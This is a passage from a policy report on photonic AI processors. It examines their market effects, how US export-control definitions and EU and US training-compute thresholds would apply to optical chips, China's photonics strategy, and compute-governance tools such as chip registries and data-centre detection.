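| Works as a coprocessor for inference | Optical processor companies, older chip factories, busy data centers | Nvidia, in part | Memory, packaging, lasers, software | Reasoning from costs and energy use |
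| Replaces most electronic arithmetic | Owners of the best optical designs, laser and memory makers | Nvidia and TSMC, unless they adapt | Memory, lasers, electricity, sites | Speculation about a machine nobody has built |

**Light connects electronic chips.** Lumentum's revenue rose 83% to $3.0 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. The company expects demand for its most powerful lasers, which supply optical links inside processor packages, to start rising in the second half of 2027. Its leading customers should deploy such links on a large scale in 2028, according to *Lumentum电话会*, 鲍's report on the company's August earnings call.

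New companies can still enter this market. Lumilens, a two-year-old American company, has raised $900 million and reports billions of dollars in orders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Optical networking startup Lumilens launches with $900M in funding* (2026). Its chips are meant to connect thousands of GPUs. The company adds a supplier of links, but its product is most useful to customers that can afford thousands of GPUs, so better links will probably help large buyers more than small ones.

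Optical links could also help makers of less advanced chips. Lightelligence's Hummingbird accelerator, for example, uses light to connect 28-nanometer electronic chips. CSIS points out that when moving data is the bottleneck, such a system could outperform one with better chips and slower links. Lightelligence claims advantages for Hummingbird on some tasks but had not published figures to support them when CSIS wrote.

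In China, optical links haven't stopped a company that already makes processors from dominating. Huawei had nearly the whole market for links between GPUs in 2025. Lightelligence led only among independent suppliers, with 88.3% of their sales.

**If light works as a coprocessor for inference**, it would give cloud companies an alternative to buying more GPUs for some jobs, which could force Nvidia to lower its prices. It would also let factories that can't make advanced logic produce AI hardware. But customers would still need GPUs for training and for the parts of inference that don't suit light. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so a coprocessor that handled half of its inference would leave about three quarters of its computing on other chips.

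The savings would also go mainly to large operators, because optical arithmetic saves little energy unless many requests share the same weights. A cloud company with millions of customers can easily group requests into large batches, but a hospital running its own model usually can't. Optical coprocessors could therefore make renting from a large provider cheaper for the hospital than running a private machine.

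**If light replaces most electronic arithmetic**, Nvidia could lose the advantage of its chip designs, and AI companies would need much less of TSMC's advanced logic. But Nvidia would still have its software, its customers, its rights to laser capacity and enough money to buy or copy a successful rival. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would probably gain, because faster arithmetic is useful only if memory can supply data quickly enough.

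How widely photonic chips spread AI compute would depend on how many companies could build a competitive optical core. If the design needed only old equipment and widely available lasers, dozens of factories could make it, and prices would fall. If it depended on one company's patents or a scarce material, the company that controlled them could end up with as much power as Nvidia has now.

### Does cheaper compute disperse power?

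Recent history gives limited support to the argument that photonics would spread AI compute by making it cheaper, so that universities, small companies and poorer countries could afford more. AI chips have typically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as in early 2024. Over the same period, the share of AI compute owned by the five largest cloud companies rose by eight percentage points.

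Falling prices may not have caused that rise. The large cloud companies were increasing their spending by about 70% a year, much faster than most other buyers could. But the figures show that cheaper compute doesn't spread ownership when the richest buyers respond by spending more.

Suppose a university spends $10 million a year on compute and a cloud company spends $150 billion. If optical processors halve the price, both can buy twice as much, but the cloud company can still buy 15,000 times as much as the university. The gap narrows only if the cloud company runs out of worthwhile uses for extra compute, or if something other than price limits its purchases.

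The university does gain something, because some jobs need a fixed amount of compute. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, and an organization that can afford a machine to run it doesn't need a cloud company's permission to use it. Halving the price of such machines would let more organizations buy one. It wouldn't let them train a model that competes with the best, because the compute needed for that keeps growing.

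More efficient processors could either spread AI compute or concentrate it. They would let a newcomer manage with a smaller grid connection, but they would also let the owner of an existing site add computing without waiting for a new connection. OpenAI's data centers, for example, had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The benefit to existing owners is probably larger while grid connections are hard to get. Chips also account for only about half of the power a data center draws, so more efficient arithmetic would reduce only part of its electricity use.

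Renting can also spread access, since companies can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the largest users of compute while owning very little hardware. But rented compute goes to whoever can pay for it. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centers and part of another. Epoch AI calculates that if two laboratories with 20% of the world's compute quadrupled their supply every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Cheaper optical processors wouldn't change that result if everyone could buy them on the same terms.

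Photonics would do most to spread control of AI compute if it produced a cheap machine that worked well for one user or a small organization. But memory is the main limit on such a machine, so cheaper and faster memory would help small users far more than optical arithmetic would, whether the memory was connected to the processor by light or copper.

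## Could photonic chips weaken export controls on AI chips?

Photonic chips could weaken US export controls in two ways. The US wrote its limits on AI chips for digital electronics, so they may not cover a powerful optical processor. China could also make the optical part of a processor without the advanced chipmaking machines it can't buy. Neither has given China much AI compute so far, because optical processors are slow compared with GPUs and still need memory that the controls cover.

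### What the US restricts in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two kinds of export controls. Chip controls keep China and some other countries from getting powerful AI processors and their memory. Equipment controls keep China from getting the machines needed to make such processors. BIS has expanded both since October 2022, and they also cover many products made abroad with American technology.

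BIS's latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three changes to the chip controls:

- Exporters need a license for AI chips that they know will go to a data center that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.
- Exporters also need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers there.
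- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that it had decided in May 2025 not to enforce.

The first change closes a well-known gap. Chinese companies couldn't import the chips, but they could rent them in a third country. The rule is meant to prevent such rentals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

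### How the rule measures a chip

An entry called 3A090 in the US control list defines which AI chips need a license. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak TOPS × bit length of the operation

The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 TOPS with 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 TOPS with 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

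The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic, in square millimeters

The density limits make it harder to avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one. "Advanced" here means made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon rather than lying flat. Manufacturers switched to them around the 16-nanometer generation.

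eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), the US government's continuously updated online copy of the list, gave these thresholds in August:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

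A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 is exempt if it isn't designed or marketed for data centers. The thresholds match those in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule lists no change to them.

The next table applies the formula to processors from earlier sections. It uses 16 bits for Lightmatter's processor and assumes 8 bits for the others:

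| Processor | Peak TOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence's PACE | 8.2 | 66 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 1,048 |
| A 256 by 256 optical core at 1 billion cycles per second | 131 | 1,049 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 |

The B200's TPP is 7.5 times the level that triggers control regardless of density. The H100's density is about 20, more than three times the upper limit. Lightmatter's processor falls below the lowest TPP threshold of 1,600, so its density doesn't matter. If its analog core is more fairly described as 8-bit, its TPP falls to 524.

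Future optical processors could reach export-control thresholds fairly soon. A 256 by 256 core using 8-bit numbers would reach a TPP of 1,600 at 1.5 billion cycles per second and 4,800 at 4.6 billion. Many proposed designs would run at 5 or 10 billion.

### Where the wording fits light badly

Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units." An optical core is analog, so a chip with no digital processing would seem to fall outside the entry. Most photonic accelerators also contain digital circuits, and for them the text is ambiguous. The entry's performance formula adds up the performance of "all processing units," without the word "digital." A lawyer could argue either that one digital unit brings the whole chip under the entry, including its optical core, or that only the digital units count. The digital units do little of the multiplication, so counting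 only them would leave most of it out.

The broader reading seems more likely to be adopted. A note to the entry lists neural processors, coprocessors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers, and many in-memory processors are analog. The entry for complete computers, 4A090, expressly includes analog and hybrid machines, but only if they contain a chip that exceeds the limits in 3A090, so it doesn't settle what counts as such a chip.

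The density formula may let a company avoid a license by using older control electronics, though these would use more power. The formula divides TPP by chip area but counts only chips with advanced transistors, which excludes the optical chip. An optical processor with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimeters of 12-nanometer control electronics therefore has a density of 2,000 ÷ 300 = 6.7, which is above the limit. If the designer switches to 28-nanometer electronics, the counted area is zero and the density is undefined. The most natural reading is that the density limits then don't apply, leaving only the TPP limit of 4,800.

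Entry 3A090 covers only integrated circuits, so it may also fail to cover a machine built from lenses and mirrors. In the design published by Lumai's researchers, the multiplication would happen in open space, between chips that only send and receive light. The machine would perform about 67,000 TOPS with one wavelength, a TPP of 536,000 at 8 bits. If it worked as planned, it could exceed the limit more than a hundredfold without containing a chip that the entry clearly covers.

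TPP can also greatly overstate how useful an optical device is. At 8 bits, the 35,700 TOPS reported for LightGen would give it a TPP of about 286,000, 18 times the H100's. But LightGen's weights are fixed in glass, so nobody could use it to run a language model. The formula doesn't include how quickly a processor can load new weights, because GPUs have always been able to load them quickly.

### Older rules that mention optics

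Other parts of the US control list could cover some photonic processors, whatever their TPP:

- **Optical computers (4A004.c).** These use light to represent data and have logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices." A machine that converts its signals to bits after every layer probably doesn't qualify. MIT's chip might, because its signal stays optical from the first layer to the last.
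- **Neural computers (4A004.b).** These have hardware that can change the weights of its connections based on earlier data. That could describe a chip trained with light.
- **Optical integrated circuits (3A001.a.6).** This covers optical chips for signal processing that contain a laser, a light detector and waveguides. PACE 2 has an external laser, so its optical chip probably falls outside.
- **Chips with fast converters (3A001.a.14).** This covers chips that take more than 1.3 billion 8-bit readings per second and store or process them. PACE runs at 1 billion cycles per second, just below the limit if each converter takes one reading per cycle. A control chip for a 5-gigahertz design would exceed it.

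The converter rule could matter most in practice, because nearly every fast photonic accelerator needs converters. But the rule covers only converters with 8 or more bits of resolution, so a 7-bit converter is exempt at any speed, and many neural networks would tolerate the lost bit.

BIS could fix most of these problems by deleting "digital" from 3A090, extending the entry to optical assemblies, and specifying how to count bits in an analog core. These small changes would be worth making before anyone has a fast optical processor to sell. They would only affect exports, though, and China's main interest is in making its own photonic chips.

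### Why optical chips don't need the best machines

The equipment controls focus on lithography machines. The US list covers every machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometers, which includes EUV machines. For longer wavelengths, it uses this formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. A machine falls under the two main lithography entries if the result is 45 nanometers or less and it can line up successive layers to within 2.4 nanometers. With typical values for each type of machine, the formula gives:

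| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature | Under the main lithography entries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | Yes |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | Yes, if it aligns layers accurately enough |
| Dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | No |
| Older dry | 248 nm | 0.93 | 67 nm | No |

An immersion machine puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. Dry machines fall under a much looser entry that doesn't by itself require a license for China.

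Factories can't normally print features as small as the formula suggests, but optical chips don't need features that small. A silicon waveguide is roughly 440 nanometers wide, more than six times the calculated limit of the older dry machine. Chinese factories can therefore make optical cores with equipment the US doesn't try to keep from them. SMIC reportedly made Tsinghua's ACCEL chip, which suggests they already do.

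The electronics around the core are harder to obtain. A Chinese company could design them and order them from a foreign factory such as TSMC, but BIS also restricts these orders. The factory must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process is a controlled AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance or the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule narrowed these exceptions for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

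Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors and 12-nanometer electronics, so this rule would apply to a Chinese copy. It wouldn't apply to a control chip like PACE's, because its 28-nanometer process is too old. Chinese factories can also make 28-nanometer chips.

### The Chinese case for changing lanes

According to CSIS, Lightelligence's founder, Yichen Shen, told a conference in Suzhou in 2020 that photonic chips don't depend heavily on the manufacturing process and that the technology wasn't restricted. He said Lightelligence could therefore use 28-nanometer electronics to match the effect of a 7-nanometer chip, and that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had taken an interest.

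PACE, which came out a year later, supports this only in part. It was more efficient on paper than Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip, but the A100's peak speed was 76 times as high. Adding an optical core can help older electronics do more, but PACE was far too slow to replace a 7-nanometer GPU.

People close to the Chinese government took up the idea in 2023. Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, named silicon photonics as a field where China could "change lanes and overtake." Chen expected a new production line to put China at the forefront and claimed that photonic chips would have more than 1,000 times the information capacity of existing chips. The Beijing company Sintone was reportedly building the line, and its president argued that China could make photonic chips at home because they don't require EUV machines. Yao Yang, a dean at Peking University, predicted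 that photonic chips would eventually make electronic ones obsolete.

There are also signs that China's leaders are interested in photonics. The country's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for national laboratories in fields that included photonics. In February 2023, the optical physicist Gong Qihuang addressed the Politburo at a study session on scientific self-reliance. China apparently released no account of his talk, so it is unclear whether he mentioned photonic chips.

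Matthew Reynolds, who collected these statements for CSIS, took the strategy seriously but thought photonic chips were unlikely to replace electronic ones soon. Reynolds expected light to be useful first for moving data between electronic chips, and thought optical computing might be years or even decades away. Photonic processors handled only a narrow range of tasks and lacked software. American and allied companies were also investing in photonics, so China was not guaranteed to lead the field.

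Even so, Reynolds warned that the United States shouldn't assume its equipment controls would hold China back forever. The controls block the usual route to better chips, which could encourage China to spend more on alternatives. A system with optical processors and older electronics might then match an all-electronic one on certain AI tasks.

The prediction about links has held up well. Lightelligence earns most of its revenue from optical links, and Huawei uses them to join 384 of its AI processors into one powerful system, CloudMatrix 384, although each processor is weaker than Nvidia's best. Limits on single chips are less effective if a country can connect many weaker ones efficiently. Optical links already help China do that, but optical computing has yet to make a comparable difference.

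### A new laboratory and a larger chip

China has since given photonic computing more formal support. In June 2026 the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers had developed LightGen. The university runs the laboratory with Lightelligence. Jiang reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* that the laboratory will work on chip architectures, components, ways to combine optics with silicon, and the algorithms and applications needed to make photonic chips commercially useful.

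The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026) interprets the laboratory as a way around US export controls. It reports that Shanghai officials coordinated funding for the project across several science programs. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, calls optical computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power."

Zou also acknowledges that the field still faces "fundamental scientific challenges" and lacks mature software and algorithms that can make good use of the hardware. Reynolds named software as a barrier about three years earlier. A laboratory still working on fundamental problems is unlikely to supply China's data centers within a few years.

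Guangbenwei, a Shanghai start-up, has developed an optical chip with a 256 by 256 matrix, the size Lightelligence plans for PACE 3. With a second company working at this scale, China's effort depends less on Lightelligence. But matrix size is a poor guide to a chip's speed, accuracy, power use or the time it needs to load new weights.

Optical cores avoid the best-known bottleneck, EUV lithography, but export controls on memory would limit Guangbenwei and Lightelligence even if their cores worked perfectly. Under entry 3A090, exporters need a license to send China high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its package. Optical cores can't store a large model's weights, so a Chinese photonic accelerator would need smuggled or stockpiled HBM, a Chinese substitute, or slower memory.

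### China has quicker ways to get compute

China's most direct alternative is to make electronic AI chips with the machines it already has. SMIC makes 7-nanometer-class processors for Huawei with immersion lithography, by exposing some layers several times. This is slower than using EUV and makes defects more likely. But the chips can both train and run models, and programmers already know how to use them.

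China's spending plans also favor this route. The Next Web cites a reported $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers that would run largely on Chinese chips by 2028. Lightelligence doesn't plan to give customers samples of PACE 3 until 2027, so electronic chips will have to do nearly all the computing.

Foreign chips are another large source. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports an estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Estimates of smuggling are always uncertain, and the summary doesn't explain the method. If the figure is roughly right, China has obtained restricted chips with almost as much power capacity as all of OpenAI's data centers had at the end of 2025. China may also be able to buy some good chips legally, because in January 2026 the Commerce Department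 agreed to consider sales of H200-class Nvidia chips and their equivalents case by case.

Photonic processors would need enormous production to make a similar difference. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 3 million of Lightmatter's processors:

100,000 × 2,000 TOPS ÷ 65.5 TOPS ≈ 3.05 million

At about 80 watts each, they would draw about 240 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for the H100s. Lightelligence earned only about $2.7 million from optical computing in the first half of 2026.

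Rented compute has become harder for Chinese companies to get. The November rule applies once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides them with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 330 B200s or 750 H100s, enough to run many AI services but far too little to train a leading model. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run more of their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

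If that happens, Chinese companies will want more domestic chips for training, the task optical processors are least suited to. The rule could still help photonics indirectly by making investors and officials more willing to pay for any alternative to Nvidia. The license requirement applies to chips and computers in 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, so a foreign data center could probably rent out optical processors that fall outside those entries without a license. At present speeds, it would need about 11,500 of Lightmatter's processors just to reach a TPP of 12 million.

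Photonics is therefore a long-term hedge for China, and it costs little compared with the country's other chip programs. If engineers learn to build much larger and faster optical cores, photonics could make controls on EUV less important for inference and controls on HBM more important.

### China controls some of the materials

A shift to photonics would also give China more leverage over other countries, because it controls exports of several materials used in optical chips:

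| Material | Use in photonics | Chinese export license required since |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Gallium arsenide lasers | August 2023 |
| Germanium | Photodetectors on silicon chips | August 2023 |
| Indium phosphide | Lasers for fast optical links and many optical processors | February 2025 |

China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half of its germanium and refined indium. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban until November 27, 2026, but kept the license requirement.

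China's export control on indium phosphide matters most, because lasers made from it are already scarce. Lumentum and Coherent make their lasers mainly outside China, but the industry depends on wafers from China. AXT, a California company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, needs Chinese permits to export them. Permit delays could hold up optical links for Nvidia's systems as well as any future optical processors.

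This leverage would probably weaken over time, because lasers need very little metal. A 4-inch indium phosphide wafer contains roughly 18 grams of indium, so a million wafers would need about 18 tonnes, less than 2% of the roughly 1,000 tonnes refined worldwide each year. Japan, South Korea and Canada also refine indium, and Japanese companies make indium phosphide wafers. Growing good crystals and building enough factories is harder and takes years. China's controls could therefore cause a painful shortage, but they should be easier for other countries to get around than the EUV controls are for China.

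## Which other compute policies would still work?

Export controls are one of several policies that use computing hardware to govern AI. Some governments also regulate models by how much computing went into training them. They could keep registers of chips, look for large data centers and make cloud companies check their customers. Most of these policies would still work if AI moved to photonic processors, because few of them depend on how a chip multiplies. But lawmakers and researchers designed them for electronic chips, so how they would apply to photonic ones must mostly be inferred.

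### Four properties of governable compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper, argues that governments can control computing hardware more easily than data, algorithms or talent. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip can do only so much work at once, and its owner can disconnect it. The paper names four properties that make control feasible:

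| Property | Why it holds for GPUs | What photonic processors would change |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large clusters fill big buildings and draw tens of megawatts | Little for now, but much more efficient machines would be easier to hide |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | Nothing |
| Quantifiability | Inspectors can count chips and compare their rated speeds | Rated speeds would mean less |
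| Supply chain concentration | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML | Many more factories could make the optical core |

Supply chain concentration would weaken the most. Regulators could respond by monitoring the parts that few companies make, such as high-bandwidth memory and indium phosphide lasers. Memory is the better choice because every optical design needs electronic memory to store a large language model, while some can use other light sources.

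### How the law counts training operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (10 trillion trillion) floating-point operations. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York uses the same number. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

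The European wording doesn't clearly cover analog multiplication. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one "involving floating-point numbers", which computers typically store as a whole number scaled by an exponent. An optical core instead represents values as light of varying strength. A regulator could still argue that the operation involves floating-point numbers if the machine's inputs and outputs are floating-point, as they are in Lightmatter's processor. The American wording is easier to apply because it includes integers, and a digital-to-analog converter takes an integer as input.

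Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) remove much of the difficulty. They tell providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, and offer two ways to estimate the total. One uses the model's size:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training takes six operations per weight for each token, two for each of three multiplications (forward pass, backward pass and gradient). Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 trillion trillion operations on any hardware.

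The other method uses the machines:

training operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak used

This could greatly overcount an optical processor's operations. A noisy machine may repeat each calculation four times and average the readings, as Meyer and colleagues did. If the provider counted every repeat, the same model would appear to need 25 trillion trillion operations, well over the European threshold. The Commission allows an error of only 30%, but it lets providers leave out activations that they recompute to save memory, so it would probably let them leave out repeated readings too. The estimate based on model size doesn't count repeats, so it is the better choice for optical machines.

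Regulators could instead give low-precision operations less weight, as the export rules do. But an analog core's precision depends on its temperature, its laser power and how many products it adds up. A developer could report a low precision to stay under the threshold, and an inspector would struggle to disprove it.

Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objects to the equal count, arguing that relying on floating-point operations isn't technology neutral and that it is unclear how the Commission would audit the figures. Photonics strengthens the first objection, but the second applies equally to GPUs, because the developer holds the training records in either case.

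The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, according to its *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission must adjust the thresholds when developments such as "increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. That power apparently doesn't extend to the definition of a floating-point operation, which is in a different article.

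### When inference counts as training

Photonic processors aren't ready to train large models, so the method of counting matters little for now. Ordinary inference doesn't count toward any of these thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that under New York's law, companies that only host or use other developers' models aren't frontier developers. A company that only runs such models in an optical data center would be outside the law, as it would be if it used GPUs.

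Synthetic data is an important exception. If a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, and doesn't publish that text, the European guidelines count the operations used to write it. They count discarded text too. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-weight model uses a second model of the same size to write 25 trillion tokens, then keeps the best tenth for training:

1. Training on the original 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 trillion trillion operations.
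2. Writing 25 trillion tokens takes 3.5 trillion trillion, at two operations per weight for each token.
3. Training on the 2.5 trillion tokens that the developer keeps takes 1.05 trillion trillion.

The total is 10.85 trillion trillion, just above the threshold. Without the second step it would be 7.35 trillion trillion, well below.

Optical processors could be attractive for that second step because nobody is waiting for an answer. The operator can therefore group thousands of requests into large batches, where optical arithmetic saves the most energy. Reinforcement learning raises a similar issue, because the model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores. California's law expressly counts computing for reinforcement learning. Regulators should therefore ask developers about all the machines they used, including those sold only for inference.

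### What a control chip could check

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. On-chip checks would help keep the record accurate. As of April 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorized places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that early versions of these checks are accurate to a few hundred miles. Nvidia has software that can identify the country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell chips. Tang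 and Tran's working group expects location checks to help inspectors decide which chips to investigate, but not to make smuggling impossible.

An optical core can't answer a coded message, but nearly every photonic accelerator has an electronic control chip that could. The control chip could hold:

- a secret key that identifies the processor and signs its answers
- a startup check that blocks unapproved software
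- a meter that counts how many vectors pass through the converters and how often the weights change
- the calibration table that corrects the core's flaws, encrypted so that only this control chip can read it

The encrypted table is the only feature that would use a peculiarity of analog hardware. Without the table, a stolen optical core would produce inaccurate results until someone measured its flaws again. A skilled team could do that, so encrypting the table would only delay a thief.

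These checks would be easier to avoid on a photonic accelerator than on a GPU. A GPU's arithmetic and security circuits can share one piece of silicon, whereas an optical core is often a separate chip. A company could buy bare optical cores and pair them with its own control chips, which many factories can make with older processes. Swapping the control chip after assembly would be much harder because thousands of tiny metal bumps join it to the optics. A registry should therefore cover finished packages and, ideally, sales of bare optical cores and high-bandwidth memory.

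A registry could also need 30 times as many entries to cover the same amount of computing power, because it takes about 30 of Lightmatter's processors to match the peak speed of one H100. Nvidia can spread the cost of designing security features over millions of chips, while a start-up might sell only a few hundred.

### A 100-megawatt site that becomes ten times as efficient

Power use helps governments find large AI data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. It also lists a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could run about 78,000 H100s, ignoring the power needed for cooling, storage and the network between servers. The chips alone, at 700 watts each, would draw about 55 megawatts. Running at half their peak speed for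 16-bit numbers, they could reach the American thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in about 30 days.

Now suppose that some part of the site becomes ten times as efficient. The table assumes that arithmetic takes half of the chips' power:

| What improves tenfold | Power for the same work | Work possible with 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 MW | 78,000 H100s |
| Arithmetic only | 75 MW | 104,000 H100s |
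| Whole chips, including memory | 50 MW | 155,000 H100s |
| The whole site | 10 MW | 780,000 H100s |

Only the last case would seriously weaken detection. There, a 10-megawatt site could still reach 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, and it could pass for an ordinary factory. But an optical core improves only the arithmetic, so if nothing else changed, the site would still draw 75 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

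Heat would fall by the same proportion as power. Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat, including the part that lasers briefly turn into light. Measuring heat could confirm that a building uses as much power as its owner reports, but it wouldn't reveal how much computing the owner gets from that power.

Most companies would probably use better efficiency to compute more at the same site. Anyone trying to detect the site would then find the building but underestimate its capacity, by a factor of ten in the last case. With today's photonic processors, they would overestimate it, because Lightmatter's processors use over three times as much power as H100s for the same rated speed.

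Rules based on computing capacity work better than rules based on power when efficiency changes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required owners to report any cluster in a single data center capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H100s, at their rated speed for 8-bit numbers, or 1.5 million of Lightmatter's processors would reach that capacity, however much power they draw. A similar rule today would need to exclude machines that can't change their weights, because about 2,800 LightGen chips would nominally exceed the limit even though no number of them could train a language model.

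Power use was already an incomplete test for AI training, because owners can put data centers underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding a data center doesn't reveal which models it trains.

### Cloud checks depend on the customer

Cloud customer checks would change least, because a provider has to find out who is renting its machines, and sometimes what for, whether the machines use light or transistors. Providers already measure usage for billing and can cut off a customer at once.

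Compute limits might need to count total operations, which would cover optical machines. A limit in GPU-hours would miss them, and the export rules on rented computing may miss any that fall outside the US definitions of AI chips. A provider that charges by the token can estimate the total as two operations per weight for each token, so a trillion tokens from a 70-billion-weight model take about 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

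Splitting work among several providers is a bigger weakness. Members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters, the limit for each may have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to examine many more customers, including university researchers and start-ups, and perhaps compare usage patterns across accounts. If photonic processors helped many small cloud companies enter the market, customers would have more places to split their work. If large providers bought most of the processors, checks would stay manageable, but those providers would still control most of the compute.

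### Measures to help new companies enter

Governments that want less concentration could help photonic companies compete. There is little direct evidence about which measures would work for optical processors, so the case for each rests mainly on the costs and shortages these companies face.

**Research funding** could go to problems that limit every design, such as reducing optical losses, making converters more efficient and building weights that keep their setting without power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts the chip manufacturing subsidies of the United States and the EU at $50 billion each. One percent of either sum would pay for about five years of Lightelligence's research and development. China already supports the field through its new photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai.

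**Shared pilot lines** are factories where several companies can order small batches. If 20 designs share the wafers in a production run that costs $1 million, each company pays $50,000. The line also has to offer packaging, because an optical chip is useless until it is joined to its electronics, fibers and laser. Makers of optical links would want to use the same line and could pay more, so the operator might have to reserve some capacity for processors.

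**Public procurement** would give companies a customer willing to take risks, as Britain's ARIA has done for Lumai. California's law sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could test unusual processors alongside GPUs. A public buyer could promise to order a set number of servers from any company whose machines use less energy per token than a GPU at equal accuracy, so that public money rewards working machines instead of forecasts. Giving researchers credits for existing cloud services would be simpler, but it could strengthen the largest providers.

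**Open benchmarks** would cost little and could help quickly. A useful test would measure power at the wall socket, include memory, use both small and large batches, and state what share of the multiplications light performed. It would also expose weak products, whose exaggerated claims make buyers wary of good machines too.

**Competition law** could address exclusive supply deals. Nvidia's agreements with Lumentum and Coherent are nonexclusive, but they reserve future laser capacity for Nvidia. Competition authorities could ask how much Nvidia has reserved and require it to release what it doesn't use. But advance orders also pay for new laser factories, so banning them could prolong the laser shortage.

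Competition law and benchmarks seem most worth pursuing, because they would be useful even if optical processors failed. But if new chipmakers entered the market successfully, governments would have more manufacturers to monitor, which would make registries and on-chip checks harder to run.

### Whether to write the rules early

Lawmakers have reason to act early because laws change slowly and loopholes are hard to close once companies have built businesses around them. A legal definition based on what a machine does, such as multiplying large matrices with changeable weights, would cover photonic chips, analog electronics and any later hardware that does the same thing. Acting early would also give engineers time to design security features into control chips, which is much easier than adding them to machines already in use.

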